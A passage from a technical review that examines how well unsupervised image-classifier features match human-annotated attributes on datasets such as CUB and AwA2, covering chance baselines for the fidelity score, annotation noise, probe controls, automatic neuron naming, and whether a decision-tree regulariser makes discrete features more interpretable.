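| 10% | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

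Having more candidates can also raise the score, because only the best match counts. A layer of 512 four-bit features has 512 × 32 = 16,384 indicators. If these varied randomly from photograph to photograph, searching all of them would raise the score for a typical attribute only from 0.18 to about 0.19 on CUB's 5,794 test photographs.

But neural collapse makes a classifier's features similar for all pictures of a class, so the effective sample on AwA2 is closer to 50 animals than to 11,197 test pictures, and chance matches are much easier to find. The soft tree had 256 features on AwA2, each with four levels. Suppose that each level covers a random group of about 12 animals and each attribute applies to 15 of the 50. The best match for an attribute then averages about 0.61, compared with 0.43 without the search, and the fidelity is about 0.64. Random groups of animals would score almost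 as well as the soft tree. The exact figure depends on the real prevalences, but the true baseline for AwA2 is unlikely to be low.

The highest possible score also changes with the number of bits. For example, a layer of perfect detectors for attributes with 10% prevalence would have a fidelity of 1 with one bit, but only 0.70 with four bits if each feature used just two of its 16 levels. For each of the 14 unused levels, "equals" is never on and scores zero, so the average from features to attributes is only 0.54. Ali and colleagues chose the number of features and bits for each method by its accuracy on validation pictures, so the methods they compared on CUB had from 1,024 to 16,384 indicators.

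A shuffled baseline would correct for most of this problem. The examiner randomly reassigns each attribute's values among the test photographs, which preserves its prevalence, and computes the score again with the same features. Shuffling the values among whole species instead, so that all photographs of a species still share a value, would show how much of the score comes from chance groupings of species. Both shuffles take little compute because neither requires retraining. The difference between the real and shuffled scores would measure what the network learned much better than the raw score does.

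### A tail detector, or a list of animals with tails?

When a dataset assigns attributes to classes instead of individual images, as AwA2 does, a shuffled baseline can't show what a feature responds to. A feature that is active for all animals with tails and no others matches "has a tail" perfectly, whether it responds to tails, to hooves or to each animal as a whole.

A real tail detector would score lower than the feature that groups species. If the tail is hidden in 20% of the photographs of tailed animals, a detector that finds every visible tail and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, which gives an F1 of 0.89. The feature that groups species has an F1 of 1.

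A feature that responds to skunks and a few other animals can similarly match "smelly". Ali and colleagues might not object, since they explicitly hope to recover properties with no particular location in the image, such as carnivore or herbivore. Such a property is "evidence-based" in their sense as long as the animal can be recognised. But this makes a match on AwA2 weak evidence that the network learned the concept rather than a list of species.

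Networks take this route even when they train on attribute labels. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict bird attributes. They calculated each attribute's score from a single 33 × 33 pixel patch to see where the evidence came from. They trained one version on each photograph's own annotations and another on values shared by the whole species.

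| Share of scores that peaked near the right body part | Head attributes | Body attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on per-image attributes | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Trained on per-species attributes | 0.80 | 0.18 |

When attribute labels were assigned per species, the network mostly used the head to predict properties of the body, wings and tail, presumably because the head identifies the species well. Saralajew and colleagues confirmed this by blurring parts of the bird. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores fell by an average of 0.755 for head attributes when the head was blurred, but by only 0.135 for attributes of other parts when those parts were blurred. Training on species names alone does even less to make a network use the tail.

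Another way to separate an attribute from its species is to use pictures of birds that don't exist. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) generated 38,400 realistic pictures of 33 CUB species with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Ordinary image generators tend to ignore such requests and draw a normal blue jay. *SUB* therefore generated two pictures together, one of the jay and one of a bird that naturally has the attribute, and kept them similar during the early steps of generation. A vision-language model and then human annotators filtered the results.

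When Bader and colleagues showed the yellow-crowned jay to a network trained on attribute labels, it predicted a blue crown, along with every other attribute of a normal blue jay. Models failed to detect changed attributes reliably whether they were trained on class-level or image-level labels. Generated pictures may differ from photographs in other ways, which could explain part of the failure. Still, such pictures could test unsupervised features directly, because a feature for "yellow crown" should activate on the altered jay, while a feature for a group of species should not.

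### Errors in the bird annotations

CUB's per-image attributes make it a fairer test than AwA2, but only one crowdworker, not a bird expert, annotated each photograph. *Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the example of a belly that some workers call red and others rufous, a reddish brown. To reduce the noise, the paper gave each species the majority value for every attribute and kept the 112 attributes that were then present in at least ten species. *Learning Decision Trees Recurrently Through Communication* (Alaniz, Marcos and colleagues, 2021) also used class-level attributes as the human reference. Class-level attributes remove many errors, but they bring back AwA2's problem and ignore real differences within a species, such as those between males and females.

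Saralajew and colleagues compared the per-image and per-species labels for the 112 attributes and found that they agree on about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Agreement rises only to about 84% for the 55% of annotations that workers marked as certain, so most of the disagreement doesn't come from careless guesses. In 64% to 65% of the conflicts, the worker saw the attribute in the photograph although it is labeled absent for the species. In the rest, the species normally has the attribute but the worker didn't mark it, often because the part was out of view. Workers also made plain errors, such as describing the body and tail of birds in photographs that show only the head.

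Agreement of 82% could also arise by chance, since two unrelated sets of labels that each mark 10% of the pairs as present would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. The real labels do carry information, because classifiers that received only the per-image annotations of the 112 attributes identified up to 37.5% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing. But most of the networks in Ali and colleagues' comparison achieve 80% or more on CUB, so they must use evidence that these annotations leave out.

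Annotation errors limit the F1 score that even a perfect detector can reach. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured an error rate of about 13% among crowdworkers who marked simple concepts such as "lizard" in ImageNet pictures. If an attribute is present in 10% of photographs and errors are random at this rate, 8.7% of the photographs would be correctly marked as having it and 11.7% wrongly, so a perfect detector would have an F1 of only 0.57. At a 5% error rate, its F1 would be 0.79. CUB's errors are not random, since workers mostly confuse similar options, but they still lower F1 most for rare attributes. A low fidelity on CUB can therefore result from either poor features or poor labels.

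### Probes and their controls

Probes avoid the search for a single best feature, but a flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself, so accuracy depends on the probe as well as the network's features. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task (this is unrelated to the selectivity of units for classes). If a probe scores 95% on the real property and 90% on the control, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points.

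For birds, the natural control gives each species a random value of "striped" and keeps it for all photographs of that species. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising species, but a classifier's features already contain species identity, so even a very simple probe will do well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection for language, disputing the assumption behind control tasks that random labels can't be read from the representation. With a random part of speech for each distinct word, its probe reached 74.48%, only about 20 percentage points less than with the real ones. For AwA2, low selectivity would therefore show that the test can't distinguish detecting stripes from recognising species that are labelled striped. It wouldn't prove that the probe is too powerful.

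A second control deals with this better if the annotations vary within a class. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used both kinds of control on language models. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed, which happens more often for states from early in the chain. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed the second control, by an average AUC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they detected more than position.

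The second control replaces position with species and shuffles the "striped" labels among the photographs of each species. A probe that outperforms this control must detect something that differs between photographs of the same species. This test is possible on CUB but not on AwA2, where all photographs of a species share the same label. Even passing both controls shows only that the attribute can be decoded.

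### Which score suits single features?

F1 was a sound choice for comparing one feature with one attribute. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores with two simple checks. The first randomly deleted half of a concept's positive labels, and the second added random positive labels until there were twice as many. Both changes make the concept a worse description of the unit, so a reliable score should fall. To pass, a score had to fall in more than 90% of cases, on real units from vision and language models and on idealised ones.

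Only five scores passed both checks: F1, the overlap score of Network Dissection, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy failed both, for the same reason that it was too high for the dead unit in the earlier example. AUC, which Escorcia and colleagues used for their attribute probes, failed the second check. Most failures involved rare concepts. When a concept is present in more than 10% of inputs, nearly all of the scores change noticeably in response to the extra labels, but many hardly change when the concept is rarer.

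The researchers then tested the scores on units with known meanings, such as the output unit for a class, by checking whether the right name got a higher score than wrong ones. Correlation achieved 0.88 and F1 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest F1 does worse because it reduces a unit's activity to on or off, and no single threshold suits every unit.

Correlation would also remove much of the fidelity score's chance level. Unrelated features have an expected correlation of zero at any prevalence, and flipping a feature only changes the sign. A feature that is always on has no correlation with anything, so feature Y would gain nothing. Searching over thousands of indicators for the best match would still inflate the result. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend choosing a unit's description on one set of data and evaluating it on another, whereas the fidelity score is computed on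 the same photographs used to choose the best match.

A stricter version would also match each feature to only one attribute. In the example with ten photographs, X would then be matched to yellow, crest would be matched to Z at 0.50, and the attribute average would fall from 0.86 to 0.83. Disentanglement scores go further and measure whether a representation has separate parts for independent factors. Ali and colleagues decided against these scores because human attributes are not independent, and because they wanted features that match one particular list, not just any well-separated set. A disentanglement score can establish that a representation is axis-aligned for computer-generated pictures with known factors, but for birds it would penalise a network for linking two markings that nearly always occur together in nature.

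Species that the network has never seen would provide a more practical test. An examiner could train the network on half of the species, choose the feature that best matches each attribute on that half, and compute its score on the other half. A stripe detector should keep most of its score, while a feature that matched "striped" only because it happened to group the right species should fall to chance. It would be a mistake to measure only whether the features help to classify new species, which is what Lampert and colleagues wanted attributes for, because a feature can do that without corresponding to anything a person could name.

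### Asking for a name instead of a match

All of these scores miss any concept that isn't on the annotated list. Asking people to name a feature avoids this, but the usual procedure shows them only the pictures that activate the unit most. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng point out that this measures only the share of those pictures that fit the name. A unit that responds to cats and dogs would score perfectly for both "pet" and "animal", although it doesn't respond to bears or flamingos.

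Language models and models that relate images to text can now name the concepts that units respond to. Oikarinen and colleagues compared five such automatic methods on 100 random units from each of two networks trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Crowdworkers marked which of 90 pictures per unit showed the named concept. The researchers chose the pictures to estimate the correlation between the unit's activation and the concept's presence over the whole dataset, for $720 instead of an estimated $108,000.

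| Naming method | How it finds a name | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | fits a concept to the unit's whole range of activity | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | compares the unit with an image-text model | 0.16 |
| MAIA | a language model runs its own experiments on the unit | 0.12 |
| INVERT | searches class labels and broader categories | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | a language model describes the strongest pictures | 0.12 |

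Even the best names explain only a small part of the units' activity, since a correlation of 0.19 corresponds to about 4% of the variation. Errors by the crowdworkers probably lowered all the correlations. The methods based on large language models did no better than the simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think that these methods focus on the strongest responses and so produce names that are too specific, and that the quality of the names varies more from unit to unit.

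Part of the problem may be that single units often mix several concepts, as the earlier evidence suggests, so one name can't fully describe them. Linear Explanations also described ResNet-50 units as weighted sums of concepts, and tested these descriptions using class labels and a computer model in place of the crowdworkers. The correlation rose from 0.18 with one concept to 0.29 with about four.

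Automatic naming needs a chance baseline as much as the fidelity score does. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compared three naming methods on several ImageNet classifiers and found that random names scored close to 0.5 in the first two layers. None of the candidate names fit those layers, so the best and worst names differed little, and dividing by that small difference inflated the score.

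A newer method, *LINE* (2026), uses a language model and an image generator to improve its names for units over several rounds, and reports better results than earlier methods. It lists two limits that matter for birds: it may pursue only one meaning of a unit that has several, and it needs models that understand the concept, which may not exist for specialised fields such as medical imaging. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which gives the naming model contrasting examples, used an image-text model made for skin lesions when it studied them. A general model that has rarely seen the word "supercilium", the stripe above a bird's eye, might label a feature that detects it "small brown bird".

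## Does a decision tree on top of discrete features make them more meaningful?

A decision tree seems to help a little, but the evidence is thin. In *Intersection Regularization for Extracting Semantic Attributes*, Ali, Galanti and colleagues (2021) trained networks with and without a tree on four datasets. The tree raised the fidelity score by 0.8 to 2.3 points out of 100, while a simple sparsity penalty on the features raised it by 1.6 to 3.5.

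### Why a tree might favour unmixed features

Suppose each of the four kinds of bird from the earlier example is a species. In an unmixed layer, one unit is on for stripes and another for yellow, so a tree can identify the species by testing the first unit and then the second. In the mixed layer, unit A adds the two properties and unit B subtracts them, so the four species have the values (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1).

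Any threshold on A or B separates one species from the other three. After a second test, two species still share a branch, so a tree limited to two tests identifies only three of the four species. A linear head works equally well with the mixed features, but the tree needs an extra test. It needs even more if stripes and yellow vary by degree, because the boundary between striped and plain birds then runs diagonally across the values of A and B, and the tree has to approximate it with a staircase of tests.

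Making the features discrete can discourage mixing even without a tree. If the mixed units A and B can each pass on only one bit, two of the four species end up with the same code wherever the thresholds lie, and no head can tell them apart. Unmixed units give each species its own code. But spare features remove most of this pressure against mixing, because a third unit could easily separate the two species.

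The usual procedure for building a tree, CART (classification and regression trees), also favors the unmixed units. It works greedily, trying every feature and threshold at each branch and keeping the test that most reduces uncertainty about the class. This reduction is called the information gain. Four equally common species have an uncertainty of 2 bits. Splitting on the stripe unit leaves two species on each side, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 bit. The best test on A or B leaves one species on one side and three on the other, for a gain of only 0.81 bits.

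Unfortunately, "exactly one of striped and yellow" also has a gain of 1 bit, so a tree can discourage sums and differences of attributes but not this kind of combination.

Limiting the tree's depth helps by discouraging features that each detect a single species, because a tree built from them might need 199 tests to identify one of 200 birds. But it also favours features that about half of the species share. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes about 7.6 bits of information. A test that half of the remaining species pass provides 1 bit. A test that 10% of them pass provides only 0.47 bits, so a tree would need at least 16 such tests on average. The share of species with a given attribute in CUB is typically closer to 10% than to half, so a shallow tree may make the features less like CUB's attributes.

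### Training the network and the tree together

Ali and colleagues' model has a feature extractor, a step that makes the features discrete, and two heads. It processes a photograph as follows:

1. A ResNet-50 that already knows ImageNet computes up to 512 features.
2. A quantiser rounds each feature to one of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels (one to four bits).
3. The first head, a neural network with two layers, turns the levels into a probability for each class.
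4. The second head, a decision tree, also predicts class probabilities from the levels.

The quantiser divides the range of the values evenly. With r bits, the distance between levels is

s = (x_max − x_min) / (2^r − 1)

If the values range from 0 to 6 and r is 2, then s = 2. A value of 3.4 becomes 3.4/2 = 1.7, which rounds to level 2. With a single bit, s is the whole range, so a feature counts as "yes" only if its value is above the midpoint between the smallest and largest values. One extreme value can therefore move the cut-off for all the features that the quantiser rounds together.

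Rounding creates a problem for gradient descent. If 3.4 changes to 3.39, the level stays at 2 and the loss doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and the ResNet can't learn from it. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which *Disentangled Loss for Low Bit Quantization Aware Training* (2022) credits to Bengio and colleagues. The network still rounds when it makes a prediction, but training computes the gradient as if it hadn't rounded. Suppose the loss would fall by 0.3 for each level that the feature drops. The estimator then passes a slope of 0.3/2 = 0.15 back to the value 3.4. Many small steps eventually push the value below 3, which changes the level to 1.

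The tree learns to imitate the network head rather than to predict the labels directly. During each epoch, which is one pass through the training photographs, the program stores every photograph's feature levels and the probabilities the network head gave it. At the end of the epoch, CART builds a new tree from scratch on these pairs.

From the second epoch on, the network head must also imitate the tree. If p_k is the head's probability for class k, t_k is the tree's, and y is the correct class, the loss for one photograph is

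loss = 2 × (−log p_y) + 1 × (−Σₖ t_k log p_k) + 0.001 × (sum of the feature levels)

The first term rewards correct predictions, the second rewards agreement with the tree, and the third is the sparsity penalty. The penalty matters more than its small weight suggests. Switching off 100 one-bit features lowers it by 0.1, about as much as the first term falls when the probability of the correct species rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

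### How the tree reaches the features

No gradient passes through the tree. CART builds it separately, and its output is constant within each leaf (the end of a branch), so a small change in a feature almost never changes the output. The tree's probabilities serve only as fixed targets for the network.

The tree therefore contributes to the gradient by blending its prediction into the label. The first two terms of the loss add up to three times the cross-entropy with a blended label, which is two-thirds the true label and one-third the tree's prediction. If the tree gives a cactus wren a probability of 0.7 and a rock wren 0.3, the blended label for a photograph of a cactus wren is 0.9 and 0.1. If the tree is certain and right, the blended label is the same as the true label, so the tree changes the target only on photographs where its prediction differs from the true label.

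In the earlier example with mixed units A and B, a tree limited to two tests puts two species in the same leaf and gives each a probability of 0.5. The blended label for a bird of either species is then 0.83 for the correct species and 0.17 for the other. Unmixing the features would let the tree separate the two species and would lower the total loss. But the gradient treats the tree's output as fixed, so it does not reflect this improvement. It only pushes the network head to assign some probability to the other species in the leaf.

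The tree may still have an indirect effect. Photographs that pass the same tests reach the same leaf and get the same prediction, which could strengthen the features behind those tests. The next epoch's tree can then use any change. This mechanism is much weaker than a reward for features that a single stump can use. It also resembles other ways of training on softened labels, which don't involve trees.

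### What the convergence proofs assume

Ali and colleagues call the method intersection regularisation because it looks for a predictor that a neural network can compute and a tree can approximate. They prove two results about a simplified version of it. Let θ be the network's weights, and let ω describe the tree. The quantity to minimise is

Q(θ, ω) = (loss of the network against the labels) + (loss of the network against the tree)

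An equilibrium is a pair (θ, ω) at which neither the network nor the tree can lower Q by changing alone.

The first proposition assumes that Q is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) in θ for any fixed tree, and that each refit finds the best possible tree. Under these conditions, alternating between the network and the tree brings Q ever closer to an equilibrium value. Neither kind of step can raise Q, and Q can't fall below zero, so the improvements must shrink towards zero. Because Q is convex in θ, each network step improves it by at least a constant times the square of the remaining gap, so the gap must shrink too.

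The second proposition replaces the refit with small gradient steps for both parts. It assumes that Q is also convex in ω for any fixed network, that the slope of Q is bounded, and that every saddle point has a direction in which Q clearly decreases. The pair then converges to a local minimum that is also an equilibrium.

The actual method meets few of these conditions. Ali and colleagues give a linear model as an example of a convex head, but a two-layer head is generally not convex in its weights. They also concede that finding the best tree is typically impossible and suggest that a decent approximation should be enough. CART chooses one test at a time, so it can miss better combinations, and gradient descent can't update its tree. The propositions also treat the tree as a fixed function while the network changes, but in the actual model the tree's input features change with every update.

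Even if all the conditions held, the propositions would not show whether the features are meaningful. For each of the 840 sets of features in the eight-species example, a network and a tree that both classify with certainty reduce Q to its minimum of zero, so all 840 sets are equilibria, whether or not they contain a human attribute.

### The tree's share of the improvement

The case for the tree therefore rests on the experiments. Ali and colleagues compared the full method with three reduced versions. One was a network with discrete features and an ordinary head, and another added only the sparsity penalty. The third had a soft decision tree as its only head. All four versions used the same number of features and bits on any one dataset. The table gives fidelity, with classification accuracy in brackets:

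| Version | CUB | aYahoo | AwA2 | aPascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete features only | 40.22 (80.1%) | 55.75 (98.1%) | 80.32 (95.3%) | 56.30 (74.8%) |
| With sparsity penalty | 41.82 (80.6%) | 59.20 (97.6%) | 83.31 (94.8%) | 59.80 (75.1%) |
| With sparsity penalty and tree | 42.58 (79.8%) | 61.46 (96.9%) | 84.67 (94.5%) | 61.72 (75.1%) |
| Soft tree as the only head | 32.11 (39.0%) | 35.77 (58.2%) | 68.77 (52.1%) | 33.82 (47.7%) |

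The sparsity penalty added more than the tree every time:

| Gain in fidelity | CUB | aYahoo | AwA2 | aPascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the penalty | 1.60 | 3.45 | 2.99 | 3.50 |
| From the tree | 0.76 | 2.26 | 1.36 | 1.92 |

The tree accounts for 31% to 40% of the total improvement and lowers accuracy only slightly. The largest loss was 0.79 percentage points, on CUB. On aYahoo, the loss amounts to about six of the 794 test photographs.

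Ali and colleagues also tested nine methods from other researchers, several of which look for the regions of a picture that best separate the classes. On aYahoo, AwA2 and aPascal, the network with the sparsity penalty and no tree already had higher fidelity than all nine, so the tree isn't what put the method ahead on those datasets. Yet in the abstract of the version they published in 2022, Ali and colleagues credit the tree's stumps with encouraging meaningful features and don't mention the penalty.

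High accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity either. API-Net was the most accurate of the nine on CUB, identifying 88.2% of the birds, but its fidelity was 36.77, lower than that of the plain network with discrete features.

On CUB, the version with a soft tree as its only head was 41 percentage points less accurate than the version with an ordinary head, and its fidelity was 8 points lower. The loss of accuracy is not surprising, since AIhub's *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020) reported that decision trees trailed neural networks by up to 40% on image datasets, and that hybrids of the two were also less accurate.

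The soft tree experiment doesn't establish that trees harm features. The network identified only 39% of the birds, so it may have learned too little for its features to match anything. Each branch of a soft tree also usually uses a weighted sum of all the features, which doesn't encourage unmixed ones. It is unclear how Ali and colleagues built the tree, because their description of this version cites a method for growing ordinary trees from a stream of data. The result does show why they kept a neural network as the main head and used the tree only in the loss.

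### How secure is the gain?

The tree improved fidelity on all four datasets. If the tree had no effect and each result were a coin toss, this would happen one time in 16. But the preprint gives one number per setting, without error bars, so we can't compare the gain of 0.76 on CUB with the normal variation between training runs. An obvious first check would be to repeat each version with several random seeds.

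Ali and colleagues also give results for individual attributes. They counted an attribute as better or worse if its best match changed by at least 0.05 on the F1 scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Attributes | Better with the full method | Worse | Little change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aYahoo | 64 | 23 | 4 | 37 |
| aPascal | 64 | 38 | 3 | 23 |
| AwA2 | 85 | 48 | 3 | 34 |

According to these counts, the improvement doesn't come from just a handful of attributes. But they compare the full method with the network that has neither the penalty nor the tree, so they don't isolate the tree's effect. Ali and colleagues also varied the number of features and bits and found that the full method generally had higher fidelity, but this test has the same limitation. And on AwA2, a better match may just mean a better grouping of species.

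The comparison lacks a version with the tree but without the penalty. The tree and the penalty could overlap in what they contribute, in which case the tree would add more if it were introduced first. They could also depend on each other, so that the tree might add nothing without the penalty.

The penalty might also raise the score without making the features more meaningful, by changing how often they are on. Suppose one-bit features are unrelated to the attributes, and each attribute is present in 30% of the photographs. The expected fidelity is then 45.7 if each feature is on half of the time, 48.0 if it is on 30% of the time, and 46.5 if it is on 10% of the time. The largest difference, 2.3, is smaller than the penalty's gain of 3.45 on aYahoo, where the features had one bit, but about as large as the tree's gain of 2.26. Shuffled baselines for each version would remove this doubt.

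Training length is another possible explanation. Ali and colleagues stopped training when validation accuracy fell for the second time, so different versions may have trained for different numbers of epochs. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the units of a ResNet-50 became less readable as training went on, so a version that stopped earlier could have had a higher fidelity for that reason alone.

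The tree also doesn't consistently add more on datasets where it had longer to influence the network. The full method ran for 35 to 40 epochs on CUB, about 12 on aYahoo and aPascal, and only two to four on AwA2. Since the tree enters the loss in the second epoch, it was active for more than 30 epochs on CUB and at most three on AwA2, yet it added more on AwA2. This is a weak argument against the tree, because the datasets differ in many other ways (CUB has rare attributes and noisy annotations).

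### Far more features than the tree needs

On CUB, the layer has 512 features of four bits each, or 2,048 bits, while eight bits are enough to give each of the 200 species its own code. A tree with one leaf per species has 199 tests, so it leaves at least 313 of the 512 features unused. On aYahoo, which has 12 classes, such a tree has 11 tests and leaves at least 501 features unused, although the tree's gain was largest there.

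A tree with more leaves could use more features, but the preprint doesn't give the value of the maximum depth it mentions, or report the tree's accuracy. If the tree uses only a few dozen features, a stump's tendency to select unmixed features can't directly explain an improvement in an average over hundreds of features. If the tree is much less accurate than the network head, the features don't support the short rules that Ali and colleagues wanted, whatever their fidelity.

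Researchers could test the hypothesis about stumps by giving the tree a fixed random rotation of the features, as in the experiment by Bau and colleagues, and leaving everything else unchanged. If fidelity rose as much as before, the benefit would have to come from the softened labels or some other side effect. If the gain disappeared, the case for the tree would be much stronger. Researchers could also replace the tree's predictions with equally soft labels from another source to test whether soft labels alone produce the gain.

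Ali and colleagues illustrate why the problem is ill-posed with a class label that depends only on the sign of a sum of attributes, each +1 or −1. In the most extreme set of attributes that produces this label, every attribute is a copy of the label, so the features describe only the class. They say the problem is especially hard when there are many attributes, as in CUB, or when some are redundant.

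They answer this by assuming that a shallow tree can predict the class from the true attributes. This excludes some alternatives, such as a separate detector for every species, but not those in the eight-species example. Even a tree that worked exactly as intended would therefore not be enough to identify the true attributes.

### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication of these results, so the four datasets in the original work are the only direct evidence. Later researchers have also combined image networks with trees and looked for meaningful features using only class labels, but with different methods.

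In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán put a sparse oblique tree on top of convolutional layers. Each branch tests a weighted sum of a few features instead of a single feature. This weakens the pressure against mixing. With the units A and B from the earlier example, the single test "is A + B greater than 2?" separates striped birds from plain ones. An oblique tree would therefore do as well with the mixed layer as with the unmixed one, and anyone trying to understand its decisions would have to interpret the sum rather than the individual units.

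*PDiscoNet* does not use a tree. It looks for the parts of an object using only class labels and explicit assumptions about parts. It assumes that parts help to identify the class, are compact and distinct from one another, appear in at least some of the images, and move with the object when it shifts or turns. During training, the method sometimes drops all the features of a part at once, so that the classifier can't rely on one part alone. On three datasets, including CUB, it found parts substantially better than earlier methods, without losing classification accuracy. Its assumptions exclude many features that a tree could use, such as "exactly one of striped and yellow", which has no specific location on the bird. But they suit parts better than attributes, because a method can find the wing in every photograph without learning whether the wing is striped.

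## What do other networks that classify by yes-or-no steps learn?

Networks that classify pictures in a series of yes-or-no steps can be nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, even when they learn only from class labels. It is much less clear whether the steps correspond to anything a person would name. The usual evidence is a set of example pictures. Researchers have scored some designs against human attributes, but those designs had the same attributes in their training data.

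Ali and colleagues' method passes no gradient through the tree. Other designs use the yes-or-no steps themselves to make the prediction, and most of them pass the gradient through those steps.

### A network that selects its own questions

Alaniz and colleagues split the classifier into two networks. The image network sees the picture and computes a list of yes-or-no features. The tree network never sees the picture and gets information about it one bit at a time:

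1. The tree network selects one feature from the list, say number 12.
2. The image network returns the value of feature 12 for this picture.
3. The tree network stores the answer in a table and updates an internal state that keeps track of the sequence so far.
4. It computes class probabilities from the table alone.
5. The cycle repeats until one class has a probability above 0.95 or the number of steps reaches a limit.

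After training, the same answers always lead to the same next selection, so the researchers can write out the whole network as an ordinary decision tree over the image network's features.

Selecting a feature blocks the gradient, just as rounding does. Alaniz and colleagues solve this with the Gumbel-softmax, a method that makes random choices trainable. Suppose the tree network gives three features the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The method adds random noise to the logarithm of each probability and selects the feature with the largest sum. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this selects each feature with exactly its own probability. For the gradient, a softmax stands in for the hard selection:

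yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

Here πᵢ is the probability of feature i, gᵢ is its noise and τ is a temperature. If the noise is 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3, the second feature is selected. With τ = 1, the softmax gives the three features 0.33, 0.59 and 0.09. With τ = 0.1, it gives the second feature 0.997, which is almost a hard selection. The network passes on the hard selection, but training computes the gradient as if it had passed on the softmax values. Because of the noise, features with a low current probability are also selected sometimes during training. The image network's answers use a similar softmax without noise, because one picture should always give the same answer.

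The loss is the cross-entropy averaged over all steps, so it is lower when features narrow down the class early. Training can therefore change the features to suit the tree, which Ali and colleagues' method can do only indirectly. But for the eight species in the earlier example, this doesn't favor "yellow" over "exactly one of striped and yellow". Any two features from any of the 840 sets divide the species into four pairs, so with perfect answers, the loss is 1.39 after one step, 0.69 after two and 0 after three, with either feature in the set.

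### Nearly full accuracy from a few dozen features

Alaniz and colleagues built their model on a ResNet-152 that had already learned ImageNet, and compared it with the ResNet's usual head and with ordinary trees built by CART:

| Model | AwA2 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet with its usual head | 98.2% | 79.0% | 73.0% |
| Two-network tree, class labels only | 98.0% | 78.1% | 72.8% |
| Ordinary tree on single ResNet features | 92.3% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
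| Two-network tree, with attribute labels | 98.1% | 77.9% | – |
| Ordinary tree on predicted attributes | 97.9% | 70.6% | – |

The two-network tree loses less than one percentage point of accuracy on each dataset when it learns from class labels alone. It also uses few features, with medians over repeated runs of 30 on AwA2, 42 on CUB and 46 on ImageNet. A tree for 200 bird species needs at least 199 tests, so each of the 42 CUB features appears in nearly five places on average. This favours features that are useful within many groups of birds, as attributes are, over features that detect a single species.

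The ordinary trees provide indirect evidence about mixing. CART, which tests one feature at a time, reaches 70.6% on CUB with predicted attributes but only 43.5% with the ResNet's own features. The ResNet's features contain enough information for 79.0%, so that information is evidently not in a form that suits tests of single features. However, a network that learned to predict arbitrary groups of species might give CART equally convenient features, so attributes may not be special in this respect.

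Networks trained on the same labels also used different numbers of features. When Alaniz and colleagues removed the table from the tree network and kept only its internal state, the network used 19 features on AwA2. With only the table, it used 57, and with both it used 30. All three versions identified between 97.7% and 98.0% of the animals. If human attributes were the only good way to divide up 50 animals, we would expect less variation. The three versions may still have learned some of the same attributes, but the researchers measured agreement with attributes only in versions trained on attribute labels.

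### Describing animals the network has not learned

In *XOC*, an early version of the same work, Alaniz and Akata (2019) did test the label-only features, by using them in a second system that classifies pictures of classes it has not seen in training, rather than by comparing them with attributes one by one. This system learns to match pictures to descriptions of their classes, and then chooses among descriptions of new classes. A description can be a list of human attributes, but Alaniz and Akata replaced this list with the average value of each learned feature over a class's pictures. For comparison, they also used word vectors, lists of numbers that a program called Word2Vec computes for each class name from Wikipedia articles.

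| Description of each class | AwA2 | CUB | aPascal and aYahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attributes | 66.2% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| Learned features, class labels only | 54.1% | 43.6% | 36.0% |
| Word vectors | 41.0% | 25.9% | 34.6% |

On CUB, 100 learned features come within four points of the 312 human attributes. Alaniz and Akata take this as evidence that the features are interpretable because, they argue, the task requires interpretable descriptions. But word vectors also work to some extent, even though nobody can say what a given number in a word vector means.

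The comparison also favours the learned features. A person can look up the crown colour of an unseen species in a field guide, and a word vector can be computed from text alone. A learned feature has no written definition, so its value for a new species can come only from pictures of that species. The learned descriptions therefore contain visual information that the word vectors lack, which alone could explain much of their advantage.

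### What attribute labels change

Alaniz and colleagues can add human attributes to the training through a weight λ between 0 and 1:

loss = (1 − λ) × (class loss) + λ × (attribute loss)

When λ is above zero, each feature on the list has a fixed name, such as "has black beak", and the attribute loss penalises answers that disagree with the species' annotated value. The loss covers only the attributes that the tree network selects, so the model can leave out those that are hard to predict or of little use. On CUB, it used 38 of the 312 attributes.

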